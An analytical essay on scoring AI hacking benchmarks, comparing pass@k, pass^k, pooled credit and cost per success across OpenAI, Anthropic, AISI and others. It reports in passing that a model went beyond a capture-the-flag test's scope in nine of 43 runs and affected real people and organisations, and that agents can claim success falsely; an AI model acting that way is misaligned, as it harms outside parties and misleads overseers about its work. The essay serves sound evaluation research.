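On the simulated networks, an agent passes a scenario whether it succeeds in one of 16 attempts or in all of them, so a pass can hide large differences in reliability. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine of the 11 scenarios and its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed eight, although OpenAI reports that the newer model did better on both other tests. The difference of one scenario could easily be luck, because an agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a scenario has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16. A grader like ExploitGym's would also have rejected one of GPT-5.2-Codex's eight passes, because the agent used an attack path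 that the designers hadn't intended.

By September 2026 OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench because both were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum to be distinguished from one another. A test saturates sooner when its metric allows many attempts. In the first OpenAI system card to include SRE-Bench, Astra solved all but two programs within four attempts, but its one-attempt score was still 12 points below the maximum. Switching a saturated test from pass@12 to pass@1, or to the share of tasks solved every time, might keep it useful for longer. That would not have helped with CVE-Bench, which OpenAI already scored by pass@1.

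ExploitBench pools its five attempts differently. If any attempt gets the agent's own code to run, the vulnerability earns full credit. Otherwise, the score is the number of different steps, out of 16, demonstrated across all five attempts. If one attempt shows steps 1 to 4 and another shows steps 1, 2 and 6, the agent gets credit for five steps, more than either attempt achieved. Pooling suits an attacker who can carry partial results from one attempt to the next, but it gives too high a score to an agent that gets stuck in a different place each time.

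Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it may still have failed some attempts. An agent that failed 30% of its attempts at each of the 41 vulnerabilities would still get a perfect score about nine times in ten. Astra is probably more reliable than that, since OpenAI reports the same score at the lowest reasoning effort it tested (the setting for how much the model thinks), but we can't tell from the score how much more reliable it is.

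### Limits and settings can matter as much as k

Because Astra may have remembered some of ExploitBench's older flaws, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns per attempt and reports that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is about 7.1 times Sol's original score and 3.4 times the higher one.

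The scores in the announcement are also each model's highest at any reasoning effort. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, for the same reason that pass@k exceeds pass@1. An attacker can also choose the best setting, but may need to spend money to find it.

Scores differ most when a different organization runs the test. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) reports separate results on the same 262 programs, broken down by type. If the four main types have equal numbers of programs, as the task names suggest, Sol fully solved about 80 of the 262, or 31%. OpenAI's one-attempt score for Sol is 55.9%. That 25-point difference is about twice Sol's gain from three extra attempts in OpenAI's test. Differences in reasoning effort, the harness or the limits on each attempt might explain it. Claude Opus 5 scored about 12% in both tests.

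### Average success and solved at least once

On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten multi-stage attacks, Astra had an average success rate of 59% and solved nine scenarios at least once. Sol averaged 27% and, according to OpenAI, solved six at least once. Astra's result was therefore 2.2 times Sol's by average success rate, but only 1.5 times by number of scenarios solved.

The two metrics are more informative together. If the average gives every scenario equal weight, Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at the nine scenarios it could solve, and Sol in 45% at its six. Astra therefore solved more scenarios and was more reliable on those it solved. The number of attempts is missing, however, and solving nine scenarios at least once is far more impressive with three attempts at each than with thirty.

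Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 shorter challenges at least once. It had a 100% success rate in two of the three categories, so both unsolved challenges must be in the third, evasion, where its average was 52%. Some of its evasion failures therefore come from challenges it never solved in Irregular's runs, so retrying would help less than the 52% suggests.

Tests with similar success rates can differ in cost per success. In the December 2025 card, OpenAI reports that in Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 80% of attempts to find and exploit vulnerabilities and 79% of simulated network attacks. The average cost per success was $5.90 in the first category, $32.80 in the second and $17.90 in the evasion category. These figures cover solved challenges, so they seem to leave out what Irregular spent on challenges the model never solved.

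The published cost for Astra is only a ratio. Irregular estimated that a success with Astra cost about a third as much as one with Sol, assuming the same price per token, so the ratio reflects only how many tokens each model used per success. If Astra's tokens cost three times as much as Sol's, an attacker would save nothing.

### Anthropic's 181 exploits

Anthropic reported a plain count when it tested whether its models could turn flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147 into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a flyingpenguin blog post critical of Anthropic, traces the 181 successes to 250 attempts in the model's system card, five for each of 50 crash categories, which is a success rate of 72.4%. The post also cites the card's finding that almost every success relied on the same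 two bugs, and that without them the rate of full exploits was 4.4%.

Both bugs were in that version of Firefox, so 72.4% is a fair estimate for someone attacking the same engine under the same conditions. The post therefore goes too far in treating the lower figure as the collapse of the original finding. Mozilla fixed both bugs in the next version, so 4.4% is a better guide for an attacker who faces that version. Even a 4.4% success rate would give about a 90% chance of at least one exploit in 50 attempts, if every attempt had the same chance. If the remaining successes also depend on a few bugs, the chance could be much lower for an attacker who starts from a different bug. Settling this would take a count of successes for each bug rather than a total.

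Anthropic also runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can produce in each, on a scale from a basic crash to full control of the program. This is another best-of metric, because only the worst crash in each project counts. Anthropic still reported both tests in its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, along with ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### 43 attempts at one challenge

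AISI has made far more attempts at a single task than OpenAI did in any of the tests above. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag challenge that AISI ran 43 times with Mythos 5. If a model failed all 43 attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate would be about 7%, compared with 17% after 16 failures.

More attempts also expose behaviour that a test with few attempts can miss. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. A random sample of three runs, the number OpenAI used for CVE-Bench, would have missed all nine almost half the time.

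AISI's published results at different token limits show how much a larger token budget per attempt improves performance, but calculating pass@k also requires the results of repeated attempts at each task.

### What a reader needs to recover the other metrics

Whether a reader can work out a metric that the tester left out depends mostly on whether the tester published results for individual tasks:

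| Report | Successes per task | Cost | False claims of success | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Pass or fail, for simulated networks only | Irregular's tests only | No | Partly described |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | No | Tokens for some tests | No | Described for most tests |
| Irregular, September 2026 | No | Relative to Sol | No | Not described in detail |
| Vals AI | Yes, apparently from one attempt each | Dollars per attempt | No | Described |
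| Dhakal and colleagues | Yes, from two attempts each | Dollars per attempt | No | Fully specified |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | Yes, from four attempts at each of 100 tasks | Dollars per attempt | Failed patches | Published |

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues come closest to publishing a complete record. They kept 150 tasks private so that future models can't learn the answers, but for the other 100 they released the verifiers and all 4,400 attempts, with the result, token count and cost of each. A reader can calculate pass@k or pass^k for any k up to four, and the cost per success. Since an attempt normally ends with a patch, the reader can also use the failed attempts to estimate how often a user would receive a bad one.

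Dhakal and colleagues released a table of all 1,456 attempts. Readers can use it to check every comparison above, but it has too few attempts per task to estimate reliably how an attacker would do with ten. Vals AI lists the score, cost and number of steps for individual programs. One attempt cost $6.68 and met all six objectives, while another cost $93.81 and met none. A reader can use such a list to calculate the cost per full solution, or per success by any lower standard, but can't tell what a second attempt would have added.

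Token counts can replace dollar costs only if they cover every kind of token. For SRE-Bench, OpenAI compares the models by output tokens, the ones a model writes. The two plain Codex runs with GPT-5 used 183.7 million tokens of all kinds, at an average of about 30 cents per million, although output tokens cost $10 per million. Most of the tokens must have been input that the model had already processed, which OpenAI billed at 12.5 cents per million. An estimate based on output alone would miss this input, which made up at least a third of the bill. With complete counts, a reader can apply current prices, such as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, or the $8 and $40 that *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives for Anthropic's newest models.

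Most metrics require only four pieces of data per task: the number of attempts and successes, the total cost and the limit on each attempt. Suppose OpenAI had reported that a model succeeded in 3 of 16 attempts at a simulated network for a total of $80. A reader could then calculate a pass@1 of 19%, a pass@12 of 99% and a cost per success of about $27. OpenAI's table of 11 scenarios would need only a few more columns to include this data.

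A developer could also show results over a range of attempt counts. OpenAI already does this in its jailbreak tests of Astra, which use prompts meant to get around the model's refusals. It reports how often the model resists all n attacks as n increases. This is pass^k with each resisted attack counted as a success, and the same kind of graph would work for hacking tests.

Verified best-of-k also requires the number of failed attempts that the agent presented as successes. If the model in the example had also claimed success in five of its 13 failed attempts, only three of its eight claims would be real, and an attacker who couldn't check them would have a 38% chance of picking one that works. Dhakal and colleagues ask future papers to report repeated runs, costs split by success and failure, and enough detail on each challenge to study the failures, but they don't ask for the number of false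 claims. Their own scoring searches the record of each attempt for the correct flag, so an agent that confidently reports a wrong flag gets the same score as one that admits defeat, even though the first would be much worse for its user on a target with no flag to check.
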